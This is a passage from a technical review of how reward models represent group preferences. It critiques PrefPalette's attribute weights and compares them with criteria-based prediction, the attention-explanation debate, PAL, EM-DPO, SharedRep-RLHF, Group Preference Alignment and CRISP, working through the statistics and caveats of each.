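| Articulated | The same measurements, plus a language model's scores on criteria stated in words |
| Full | The text itself, with or without the scores, whichever predicts better |

Language models proposed most of the criteria. In one method, they suggested missing criteria based on texts for which the existing criteria gave wrong predictions. Gemma 4 31B then rated whether each text satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. For stories, the strongest criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, and small tensions that make the reader want to continue.

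A longer search might always find more criteria, so Spangher and colleagues estimated how much they had missed. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of undiscovered species. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to known species, few species are probably left to find. Let G be the improvement from the last round of proposals, and μ the share of those proposals that were new. The estimated value of everything still undiscovered is at most

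G × μ / (1 − μ).

If the last round improved the result by 0.006 and 40% of its proposals were new, the criteria not yet found would add at most 0.004. This assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first.

They measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots a classifier's hit rate against its false alarm rate. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen popular text above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Suppose two popular stories score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of a popular and an unpopular story, the model misranks only the one scored 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. AUC resembles preference accuracy, except that the two texts don't have to come from the same thread.

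These are the results for the two subreddits:

| | Story upvotes (r/WritingPrompts) | Joke upvotes (r/Jokes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable model | 0.609 | 0.634 |
| Articulated model | 0.665 | 0.721 |
| Full model | 0.792 | 0.760 |
| Share of the recoverable signal that criteria capture | 57% | 85% |

The last row divides the articulated model's improvement over chance by the full model's. For stories, this is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. Increasing the number of story criteria from 8 to 144 raised the articulated model's AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, but its estimated limit is 0.668, well below the full model's 0.792.

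Criteria such as misdirection and shareability worked well for humour, which Spangher and colleagues had expected to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The scored sample contains only jokes of at least 200 characters, so the result might not hold for one-liners.

Criteria captured community votes least well across the 28 tasks with the necessary results. The median gap between the full and articulated models was 0.047 for votes, 0.044 for gatekeepers' decisions and 0.022 for experts' selections. The difference between votes and gatekeepers' decisions is negligible, but votes had a larger gap than experts' selections in all six fields with both. The gap tended to be larger when more people contributed to a judgment (a correlation of 0.46), although most of the variation between tasks remains unexplained.

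One interpretation is that large groups develop shared norms that nobody can fully state, which the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues consider this plausible but don't claim to have shown it.

### Is the gap really about taste?

A full model can also use clues unrelated to quality. When Spangher and colleagues compared only stories with similar positions in their threads, the gap shrank by about 30%. They also listed 70 suspicious features of the stories and subtracted from the full model's scores whatever a linear combination of these features could predict. This lowered the model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still clearly above the criteria's AUC.

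This correction is harsh because it also removes real quality that correlates with a suspicious feature. For jokes, it lowered the full model's score to 0.641, below the articulated model's. The full model stayed ahead in only three of the thirteen tasks checked this way. Stories are one of the three, so the evidence for a gap is much stronger for r/WritingPrompts than for r/Jokes.

Weak judges don't seem to explain the gap either. Prompts tailored to each judging model improved the criteria's AUC by at most 0.05, and by about 0.01 for stories. Separate models for different genres of story didn't help.

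But another experiment suggests that words can capture much of what makes a story popular if they describe that particular story, and that this information is lost when a judge reduces the story to scores on general criteria. Gemma wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes, and the researchers trained a model on the descriptions alone. With all the training data, this model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the stories, so the descriptions kept 77% of the stories' advantage over the criteria. In a smaller test, removing all praise and criticism from the descriptions made almost no difference.

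Two people read 50 texts from each task that the full model had judged much better than the criteria had. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or novelty. Novelty is a particular problem for PrefPalette, whose attribute predictors read one comment at a time. The predictors can detect an exciting tone, but not that the same joke appeared last week.

Giving a model a community's own rules may not improve its predictions. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) examined models that predict which comments Reddit moderators remove. Models given the subreddit did better than those without it, but adding the official rules to the subreddit's name did not improve ChatGPT's predictions further.

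### What this means for a list of 19 attributes

The story criteria were chosen for r/WritingPrompts and scored by a 31-billion-parameter model, but even with up to 144 of them, they captured only 57% of the recoverable signal. PrefPalette's 19 attributes have to serve every community and don't cover qualities such as accuracy or originality, so on their own they would probably capture less in a community like r/WritingPrompts. This is untested, because Li and colleagues report no version of PrefPalette that uses the attributes without the text.

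A reward model that relied on a list alone would also make worse choices. When the full and articulated models preferred different stories for the same prompt, the readers' favourite matched the full model's choice 1.5 times as often as the articulated model's. Training a language model on such a list could gradually remove whatever the list omits. Spangher and colleagues found a hint of this in machine-written stories. The articulated model ranked the full model's favourite at about the 70th percentile on average, while the full model ranked the articulated model's favourite at only about the 60th. The researchers didn't train a language model on either set of scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

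PrefPalette avoids this limit on accuracy by adding the attributes to a full encoding of the text, but the attributes then have less to contribute. Spangher and colleagues report results for models trained on the text alone and for models that also used the criteria. In the eight tasks based on community votes, adding the criteria changed the AUC by between −0.006 and +0.034, with a median of about +0.004. For jokes it rose from 0.747 to 0.760, and for stories it fell from 0.792 to 0.790. PrefPalette's gain of 1.2 points is on a different scale but is also small. A model trained on enough of a community's votes seems to learn most of the information that named properties could add.

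Attributes may be more useful when votes are scarce. With 6,000 stories, the model trained on short descriptions did better than the one trained on the stories themselves (AUC 0.746 vs. 0.714), but with 24,000 it did worse (0.763 vs. 0.787). Li and colleagues had at least 10,000 pairs for each community and don't report how the attributes' benefit changes with less data. The gain could be well above one point for a small or new forum, which might have only a few hundred usable pairs.

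## What the learned weights show about a group

Attributes might be worth using even if they barely improve prediction, because they could explain what a community likes. Li and colleagues present PrefPalette's importance weights as such an explanation. The weights show which attribute predictors the model draws on, but not whether a community likes or dislikes an attribute. There is also little evidence so far that they track real preferences.

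### From weights to a profile

PrefPalette computes 19 importance weights for every comment. To describe a community, Li and colleagues average each attribute's weight over the community's comments:

importance of attribute i in community k = (sum of αᵢ over the comments from k) / (number of comments from k)

If humour had weights of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.07 on three comments, its importance would be their average, 0.07. The 19 averages add up to 1, as the weights on each comment do.

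| Community | What people post there | Highest weights | Lowest weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/AskHistorians | Detailed answers about history | Verbosity, stimulation | Security, power |
| r/MaliciousCompliance | Stories about following an order so literally that it backfires | Sarcasm, directness | Assertiveness, power |
| r/RoastMe | Insults, at the target's own request | Directness, sarcasm | Achievement, security |
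| r/femalefashionadvice | Advice on women's clothes | Hedonism, tradition | Sarcasm, power |
| r/2meirl4meirl | Bleak jokes about one's own life | Tradition, humour | Formality, assertiveness |

Most of these look right, but it is hard to see why tradition comes top in r/2meirl4meirl, and Li and colleagues don't discuss it. It is also puzzling that achievement has its highest weight in r/nottheonion, a forum for real news stories that sound like satire.

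The differences between weights may be small. For three communities, the paper gives figures that appear to be average weights in percent. In r/humor, the top three are stimulation (7.80), empathy (7.67) and humour (7.48), so a slightly different training run could easily reorder them. The paper's discussion describes the model as emphasizing empathy and supportiveness in r/confession, but the top three there in these figures are stimulation, directness and hedonism.

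Stimulation has the largest learned weight in all three communities. Li and colleagues infer that intellectually engaging comments do well across communities. The weight may also be large because the "stimulation" predictor's hidden state happens to contain generally useful information about a comment.

### What a weight leaves out

A softmax never produces a negative number, so sarcasm could have a high weight whether a community loves it or hates it. The high weight for tradition in r/2meirl4meirl could mean that members like appeals to tradition or that they vote them down.

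*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for analysing preference data, avoids this ambiguity by reporting two numbers for each trait. Relevance measures how often the trait distinguishes the two responses, and strength, which can be negative, measures how much people favour it. Politeness had a relevance of 0.42 in data from general chatbot arenas and 0.34 in the MultiPref dataset, but only the MultiPref annotators appeared to prefer polite responses.

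An attribute with a high weight can still have little effect, because its contribution cancels out if it is the same for both comments in a pair. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) makes the related point that moving weight between two sources with identical content leaves the output unchanged. PrefPalette's 19 predictors all started as the same language model and read the same reply, so their contents probably overlap a lot.

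Adding an attribute lowers the weights of the others. In the earlier example with three attributes, humour had a weight of 0.60 and supportiveness 0.27. If a developer adds a second, identical humour predictor, each humour predictor gets 0.37, for a total of 0.75, and supportiveness drops to 0.17, although nobody's taste has changed. PrefPalette's list has no exact duplicates, but supportiveness, politeness and empathy are closely related.

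A low weight also does not show that a community is indifferent to an attribute. The text encoder processes the whole comment, and if it already captures a community's preference for jokes, the humour predictor adds little. Attribute dropout makes this more likely, because it trains the text encoder without the predictors for much of the time.

### The check against human ratings

Li and colleagues checked some of the weights using their four annotators' comparisons of r/AskHistorians comments, with 100 pairs per attribute. They correlated the majority ratings, given on a five-point scale, with the community's votes. For verbosity, they used character counts instead of annotators and added a second community where verbosity had a low weight.

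| Attribute | Community | Importance weight | Correlation with votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | High | 0.12 |
| Stimulation | r/AskHistorians | High | 0.10 |
| Security | r/AskHistorians | Low | −0.04 |
| Power | r/AskHistorians | Low | −0.06 |
| Verbosity | r/HighQualityGifs | Low | −0.06 |

They conclude that the weights "accurately reflect attribute-preference relationships". But with 100 pairs, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√99, or 0.10. The 95% confidence intervals are about −0.10 to 0.29 for stimulation and −0.25 to 0.14 for power. The difference between the two correlations is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.14 if we treat them as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard errors would take about 400 pairs per attribute.

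The verbosity result may be more precise. Counting characters takes little effort, so the researchers could have used thousands of pairs, but they don't give the number. Even if the correlation of 0.12 is exact, length would account for only 1.4% of the variation in votes (0.12²).

Another problem is that Li and colleagues count positive correlations for high-weight attributes as confirmation. The weights have no sign, so a correlation of −0.5 would fit a high weight equally well. Without their signs, the correlations are 0.12 and 0.10 for the high-weight attributes and 0.04 to 0.06 for the low-weight ones. These results are compatible with the weights being informative, but they would also be unsurprising if the weights meant nothing.

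### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that read a text word by word and use attention to combine the words' hidden states. Their main attention formula has the same form as PrefPalette's.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace first deleted each word in turn and measured how much the model's prediction changed. For movie reviews, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was only about 0.3. They then searched for different weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the model had put a high weight on "waste". Shifting the emphasis to "was" left the estimated probability of a positive review at 0.01. If both sets of weights give the same prediction, it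 is misleading to present one of them as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that a model's attention weights can't take just any value, because a trained part of the network computes them. So they trained complete rival models to make the same predictions with different weights. The rival models did so, but their weights differed less from the original model's than those Jain and Wallace had found by adjusting the weights for each text separately.

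Next they passed the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On movie reviews, this model reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival's weights. The original weights therefore held real information about which words mattered. (On one of the four datasets, about anaemia, the rival's weights did just as well.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reaches its output. PrefPalette's profile of r/AskHistorians is plausible in this sense. Pruthi and colleagues showed that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, in a study described in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022). They trained models to put little attention on gendered words while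 still using those words to make predictions, and people who looked at the attention weights wrongly believed that the models were unbiased.

The survey also reports that the answer varies by task. Altering the weights did more damage in translation and in comparing two texts than in classifying a single text. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure faithfulness, partly because the other standard explanation methods agree only slightly with one another.

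More recent work relies less on inspecting weights and more on changing parts of a model to see what happens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this shift. For example, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. The extra attention brought no overall benefit, even though these words help the models keep track of context.

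It isn't clear how much of this carries over to PrefPalette. Its weights are easier to interpret because it weights 19 items instead of hundreds of words and applies attention only once, just before the final score. But Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem came mainly from hidden states that mix information from many words, which may also affect PrefPalette because each of its predictors summarizes the whole reply.

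Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests would be easy to run on PrefPalette. One is to fix all the weights at 1/19 and retrain. In their experiments, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on a medical task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news data because learned attention can't explain much if the model does about as well without it. PrefPalette's attributes add 1.2 points of accuracy altogether, so the learned weights can't be responsible for much more than that.

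The other test is to retrain with different random seeds and compare the weights. Li and colleagues already trained each model three times but don't report whether the profiles agreed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends similar stability checks for any inferred representation of values. It also recommends that researchers validate the labels with people.

An untrained model can also serve as a useful control. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) used gradients instead of attention to examine which words in written user profiles most influenced a film recommender. Eleven of the top 20 words also ranked at the top for a randomly initialized model, so their high ranking couldn't be evidence of what the recommender had learned about taste.

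### Changing one attribute at a time

A better test would be to change one attribute of a comment and check whether predicted and real approval both change. Both versions should be machine-written, as in *RATE*, so that incidental changes such as corrected typos don't distort the comparison.

For r/AskHistorians, researchers could take 400 answers and make a more and a less stimulating version of each. PrefPalette would score both versions, and the average gap would have a sign, unlike an importance weight. Members of the forum would then see the same versions, without votes or usernames, and choose the one they'd rather upvote. With 400 independent choices, the standard error would be at most 2.5 percentage points, so a 60% preference for the more stimulating versions would be clear. (Posting the rewrites on Reddit would produce real votes, but it would also mean experimenting on people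 without their consent.)

| PrefPalette's score for the more stimulating version | Members' choices | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher | They prefer it | The model has learned a real preference |
| Higher | No preference | The model relies on something that usually accompanies stimulation |
| No different | They prefer it | The model has missed a preference, whatever the weight |

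Repeating this for security and power would show whether attributes with high weights matter more than those with low ones. ValueScope's approval curves already cover the first half of the experiment by recording how predicted votes change when a comment is rewritten. No one seems to have tried the second half, with community members.

### Comparing weights with what people say they value

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* shows that people's stated values are an unreliable guide to what they reward, so asking members what they value would be simpler but would not be a dependable check on the weights. The study compares the ratings that 1,396 of PRISM's 1,500 participants gave to 29,347 chatbot responses with the priorities they had stated before chatting.

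The researchers measured seven attributes in the text of each response, for example by counting cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. People who gave an attribute higher priority did not clearly rate responses higher for having more of it. Each standard deviation of priority changed the effect of the text measure by an average of 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08. But people did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on the attributes the rater prioritized. The corresponding figure was 0.93 points, which is small but statistically clear.

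So the stated priorities did mean something, and the text measures were partly at fault. The number of cautionary phrases, for instance, was almost unrelated to how safe people thought a response was. PrefPalette's unvalidated predictors could have the same problem.

Response length had the strongest influence on ratings, though the survey didn't cover it. A response one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points, after adjusting for the model and other features. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. Asking community members in a survey whether answers are too long might therefore be more informative than asking how much they value conciseness.

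Neither kind of statement helped much with prediction. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding written feedback from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 points, compared with 1.11 points from using a better general model. One reason is that a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate personal weights. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02. Weights are much easier to estimate for a subreddit with thousands of pairs, at least for its voters as a whole.

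People may be more helpful correcting a profile than writing one from scratch. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) inferred people's preferences from their choices, described the inferences in plain language and let participants edit them. In two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas (450 people) and one on films (449), the edits improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen. Members of a subreddit could review its profile in the same way, but PrefPalette would need signed weights and a way to use the corrections.

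## Other ways to represent group preferences

Li and colleagues fixed PrefPalette's list of 19 attributes in advance. Other systems learn their own dimensions from people's choices, search for groups that nobody has labelled, or start from preferences and norms written in words. Nobody seems to have compared these systems with PrefPalette on the same data, so any comparison has to rest on how each one works and its own experimental results.

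### Learned prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. In this model, each person has a favourite point in a space of possible texts and likes a text less the further it is from that point. A favourite point in the middle can represent a taste for moderate formality, which a single weight can't.

PAL takes preference pairs along with a record of who made each choice. From everybody's choices together, it learns K prototypes, p₁ to p_K, which are ideal points that the whole population shares. For each person i, it learns only K weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The person's own ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes:

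aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢ_K p_K

The output is a personal score for each response x:

dᵢ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(aᵢ)‖²

Here f is a neural network, also shared, that maps texts and ideal points into the space where PAL measures distance. The score is a distance, so lower is better.

In an invented example, f leaves everything unchanged and texts are described by their formality and humour. The two prototypes are at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so a person with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal point of (0.7, 0.3). The squared distance from this point is 0.02 for a formal reply at (0.80, 0.20) and 0.41 for a joking reply at (0.25, 0.75), so the model predicts that this person will prefer the formal reply. In the real system, the axes come from the network and have no names.

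The example also shows a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Every ideal point has to lie between the prototypes. Someone who wants replies to be both very formal and very funny, at (0.9, 0.9), is far from the line between the two prototypes in the example, and the closest point the model can represent is (0.5, 0.5).

A second version, PAL-B, makes the ideal depend on the prompt. The researchers tested both versions on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with two prototypes. Ten people supplied the training data. The researchers then used ten comparisons from each of 31 new people to set that person's weights.

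| Model | Accuracy for the ten people in training | Accuracy for the 31 new people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, one model for everybody | 59% | 55% |
| P-DPO, an earlier personalized method | 91% | 55% |
| PAL-A | 90% | 73% |
| PAL-B | 93% | 92% |
| PAL-B, with the underlying language model frozen | 80% | 75% |

These results are less impressive than they look because the labels are artificial. The dataset's creators had relabelled the pairs so that most of the ten people always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one. Chen and colleagues did the same for the new people, assigning 70% of them at random to prefer long summaries. The model therefore only had to learn to judge length and to tell which length each person preferred. Also, P-DPO does badly on new people simply because it gives them all the same general profile and doesn't use their ten comparisons.

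PAL also did well on real choices between AI-generated images, but the researchers used a single prototype in that test, so the gain can't come from modelling differences between people. The annotators had followed a strict rubric, and when several of them judged the same pair, they agreed 94% of the time.

The strongest argument for PAL is that it needs little data from each new person. Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified version with a linear f, that the number of comparisons needed from a new person grows with the number of prototypes, not with the size of the text encoding. The same should hold if each "person" is a whole subreddit. PAL could then produce a usable description of a small forum's preferences from far fewer votes than training a separate reward model would take, provided that those preferences lie between those of forums in the training data.

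### Hidden groups

PAL treats each person as a blend of groups, whereas *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes that each person belongs to one of K groups, but that nobody knows which. Its method, EM-DPO, takes the same input as PAL and learns a separate language model for each group, the size of each group, and each person's probability of belonging to each group.

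It starts with K copies of a language model and alternates between two steps. The first estimates membership. If ηₖ is the current estimate of group k's share of the population, the probability that person i belongs to group k is

γᵢₖ = ηₖ × (probability of all of i's choices under model k) / (the same product, added up over all K groups).

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and a person has made three choices. Model 1 gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. Model 2 gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.060. The probability that the person belongs to group 1 is then 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.060), or about 85%.

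The second step retrains the models with DPO. This person's choices have a weight of 0.85 when training model 1 and 0.15 when training model 2. Each group's new share is the average of its membership probabilities. As the models become more specialized, the memberships usually become more certain.

This only works if the data contain enough information to separate the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that one comparison per person isn't enough, however many people take part. Their proof uses a population split evenly between two exactly opposite tastes. Each option in every pair is then chosen half the time, as it would be if everyone were indifferent.

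The same problem affects uneven splits. Take three replies, one formal, one neutral and one joking. People who like formality prefer each reply to the next one down 90% of the time, and people who like jokes do the reverse. Here are two invented populations:

| | 70% like formality, 30% like jokes | 40% like formality, 60% are indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal beats neutral | 66% | 66% |
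| Neutral beats joking | 66% | 66% |
| Formal beats joking | 70% | 70% |
| **Choosing from all three:** formal | 63% | 56% |
| neutral | 10% | 24% |
| joking | 27% | 20% |

The two populations give identical results when people choose between pairs of replies, and adding more kinds of reply wouldn't distinguish them. The choices of a person who likes formality and one who likes jokes cancel out, so their combined results match those of two people who have no preference. A developer who saw only these results couldn't tell whether 30% of users wanted jokes or none did.

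Letting people choose from all three replies solves the problem because indifferent people pick the neutral reply a third of the time, while people with strong tastes in either direction rarely do. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from econometrics, under which choices among three or more options can reveal the full distribution of tastes, even with one choice per person. The theorem assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, and that people's tastes don't affect which options they see. The alternative is to collect many varied comparisons from each person, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

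In practice, three options helped only partly. The researchers simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made one choice. EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposite personalities rose from 52% and 55% with two options to 58% for both with three. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%, so data that can identify the groups in theory may still be hard to learn from. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, which may explain part of the gain.

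A second experiment simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using the countries' answers to opinion polls. Each person answered 32 questions. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5% over the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model and 74.0% for models trained with the country labels, so even knowing the groups helped little. Accuracy improved most for the British, the smallest group (71.0% vs. 68.1%), but fell for Indonesia. For each country, the evaluation used whichever of EM-DPO's models did best on the test data, which slightly favours a set of models over a single one.

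EM-DPO's results can depend on its starting point, and developers have to choose the number of groups. But pooling data from similar people may be a good compromise when each person supplies little of it. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics* describes PREC, a method that learns a few reward models from simulated robot users' good-or-bad labels. When this feedback was sparse and noisy, PREC worked better for the users overall than either one model for everybody or a separate model for each user.

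### Shared features for known groups

If the groups are known, the simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each, as Chakraborty and colleagues do in MaxMin-RLHF. But a small group may have too little data to train its own model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) addresses this by having all the groups share most of the model.

The input is a set of preference pairs, each with a label for the annotator's group. The reward for group u is

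r_u = φ · (B w_u),

where φ is a language model's encoding of the prompt and response. The matrix B turns the encoding into K features, and training fits it to everybody's choices. Only the K weights in w_u belong to the group. If φ has 1,000 numbers and K is 16, a group needs 16 weights of its own instead of 1,000. The output is one reward function per group.

SharedRep-RLHF learns B's columns from the preference data. If they measured formality, humour and so on, the reward would be a weighted sum of named attributes. The learned columns should fit people's choices better, but nobody has named them.

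Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method with two simulated groups that partly wanted the same things. For film reviews, the majority liked concise texts, and the minority liked a mixture of concise and positive ones. For maths problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. The researchers trained language models on the learned rewards and scored the results by the minority's true preferences:

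| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared features | Maths: separate models | Maths: shared features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

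Sharing features helped the minority at every size for reviews, but for maths only when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. Above that share, the minority did slightly better in maths with a separate model. This makes sense if the shared features fit the minority imperfectly, which matters less when a separate model would have very little data to learn from.

The maths results look noisy, though. With separate models, the minority's score was lower at 5% of the data than at 1%, although more data shouldn't lower it. The reported margins of error, at most 0.004, evidently don't cover all the variation between training runs. So the exact size at which sharing stops helping is uncertain, and the doubling at 5% is probably due partly to luck.

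The experiments also favour sharing features between groups, because they use two groups designed to have traits in common. A minority whose tastes were unrelated to the majority's would gain little from sharing, since the features would come mostly from the majority's choices.

### Preferences in words

*Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes et al., 2025) describes groups in plain language. It uses logs from Microsoft Copilot and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to compare novice programmers with experts, and writers in the United States with writers in China. A classifier distinguished novices from experts based on their conversations, and the writers were grouped by location data.

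GPT-4o first reads a user's next message to judge whether the chatbot's last reply satisfied them, and notes what they seem to have wanted. It then compares batches of these notes from the two groups, lists the differences and rates how significant each one is. The significant ones become a rubric for that kind of task. For debugging, the rubric might record that novices want step-by-step guidance while experts want technical depth. If the groups want much the same thing, the rubric stays empty and the chatbot treats them alike.

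A rubric can be put in the chatbot's prompt or used to create preference pairs for DPO. To make a pair from a reply that a novice liked, GPT-4o writes a second reply that follows the experts' rubric, and training treats the second reply as the one that novices reject. This assumption is risky because a novice might like both replies.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o playing a member of each group and choosing between the customized reply and the original model's. Ties make up the rest:

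| Group | Rubric in the prompt: wins and losses | Training on rubric-based pairs: wins and losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice programmers | 66% to 25% | 71% to 26% |
| Expert programmers | 57% to 42% | 53% to 41% |
| Writers in the US | 46% to 54% | 55% to 27% |
| Writers in China | 59% to 24% | 55% to 21% |

GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so it may have rewarded its own idea of what a novice or a Chinese writer wants. Mondal and colleagues compared its judgments with those of ten people on 70 examples and found agreement of 69–81%, depending on the group. The people who judged the writing were from India and the United States, so this check doesn't cover the results for China.

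Two other tests suggest that the rubrics contain more than stereotypes. When the researchers shuffled the labels for novices and experts, GPT-4o found fewer valid differences for most kinds of task. If it had relied only on stereotypes of the two groups, shuffling should have had little effect. A rubric derived from Indian users' conversations won 64.5% of comparisons for Indian users, but 42% for American and 39% for Chinese users.

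This approach is the closest to named attributes. The main difference is that the names come from the data and can change from task to task, so the rubric can include things like error handling that no general list would cover. But it depends on GPT-4o's guesses about why somebody was dissatisfied. A rubric also has no numerical weights for resolving conflicts between its instructions.

### Norms turned into training pairs

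A cultural norm often concerns what to do in a particular situation, which a scale such as politeness can't express. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who receives a leaving present from coworkers in Germany. One answer recommends opening it in front of everybody, and another recommends thanking them warmly and opening it later in private. Both are polite, but the paper's norm for Germany is to open a gift on receiving it. General reward models preferred the second answer.

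CRISP starts with 1,636 written norms from three existing datasets. Language models turn each norm into up to three scenarios that don't state it. One model then tries to answer without being given the norm, and another checks whether the scenario contains enough clues and whether it reveals the norm. The system sends failed scenarios back for revision and discards those that still fail. This left 4,192 scenarios for 19 cultures, and 222 of the scenarios serve as a test called NormCompass.

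To create preference pairs, Yuan and colleagues collected answers to each scenario from several language models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the norm, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as preferred. The researchers then trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on these pairs. It scores an answer given the culture's name and the scenario, much as a reward model with a community identifier would, but its labels come from written norms instead of votes.

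They tested it by having it choose the best of 16 answers:

| Who chooses | NormCompass (out of 5) | CultureForest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Best of seven general reward models | 3.83 | 56.2 |

The CultureForest benchmark is a better test than NormCompass because it has its own grading method, whereas on NormCompass the same model produced the training labels and graded the answers. All seven general reward models did worse on CultureForest than choosing at random, including ArmoRM, which has 19 readable ratings. Generally attractive answers apparently aren't the most culturally appropriate.

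Training with CRISP also raised the CultureForest score of Qwen3-4B from 56.2 to 57.6, but left that of the larger Qwen3-8B at 60.1. Training Qwen3-4B with a general reward model lowered its score to 24.0. The paper attributes a much smaller drop in another run to answers in the wrong format, which may also explain part of this one.

No members of the 19 cultures supplied preferences for training. Human judges agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as with one another, but this agreement doesn't show that Germans agree with the norm about presents, or that the norm applies in every German office. Yuan and colleagues warn that the data may simplify varied practices and that nobody should use the model to make assumptions about individuals.

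### Comparison with named attributes

| Method | Does it need group labels? | What does a new group need? | Can members inspect and contest the description? | Does it describe a real social group? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrefPalette | Yes, the community | Votes, probably thousands | They can read the average weights, but not whether an attribute is liked, and can't edit them | Yes, a forum's voters |
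| PAL | No, but it must know which choices came from the same person | About ten comparisons in an artificial test, if its tastes lie between the prototypes | Hardly, since prototypes have no names | Not necessarily |
| EM-DPO | No, with the same condition | Retraining, unless an existing group fits | Only by comparing the models' answers | Not necessarily |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Yes | A small share of the data, if it has traits in common with other groups | Hardly, since the features have no names | Yes, if the labels are right |
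| Group Preference Alignment | Yes, or a classifier | About 1,000 conversations | Yes, they can read and edit the rubric | Yes, if the classifier is right |
| CRISP | Yes, the culture | Written norms, new scenarios and retraining | They can dispute a norm, but changing the scores means retraining | A culture, but perhaps not most of its members |

The need for group labels is somewhat flexible. An earlier version of *Group Preference Alignment* by Mondal and colleagues notes that the method can compare one group with the whole population if there is no contrasting group. PAL and EM-DPO could sort subreddits into types, but they couldn't find factions inside a subreddit because only vote totals are public on Reddit.

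The figures for new groups are only rough guides. PAL's ten comparisons were enough to tell who liked long summaries, but detecting a subtler preference would take more. The figure of 1,000 conversations comes from one test on programming, where Group Preference Alignment's win rates levelled off at that number.

Learned groups are the easiest to misread. In a simulation with three real groups, Chen and colleagues gave PAL only two prototypes. One landed near a real group and the other about halfway between the remaining two, where nobody was. Even with the right number of prototypes, their positions aren't unique. If everybody's ideal formality lies between 0.3 and 0.7, prototypes at 0.2 and 0.8 can describe them all, and so can prototypes at 0 and 1. Calling the second pair "the casual group" and "the formal group" would be a mistake, because no one has such extreme tastes.

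Similar caution applies to EM-DPO's clusters. The polling experiment shows how well the best model predicted each country's answers, not whether each cluster corresponded to a country. Before giving a cluster a social name, researchers should check it against information the model didn't use, such as members' descriptions of themselves, and see whether the same cluster appears when training starts from a different point.

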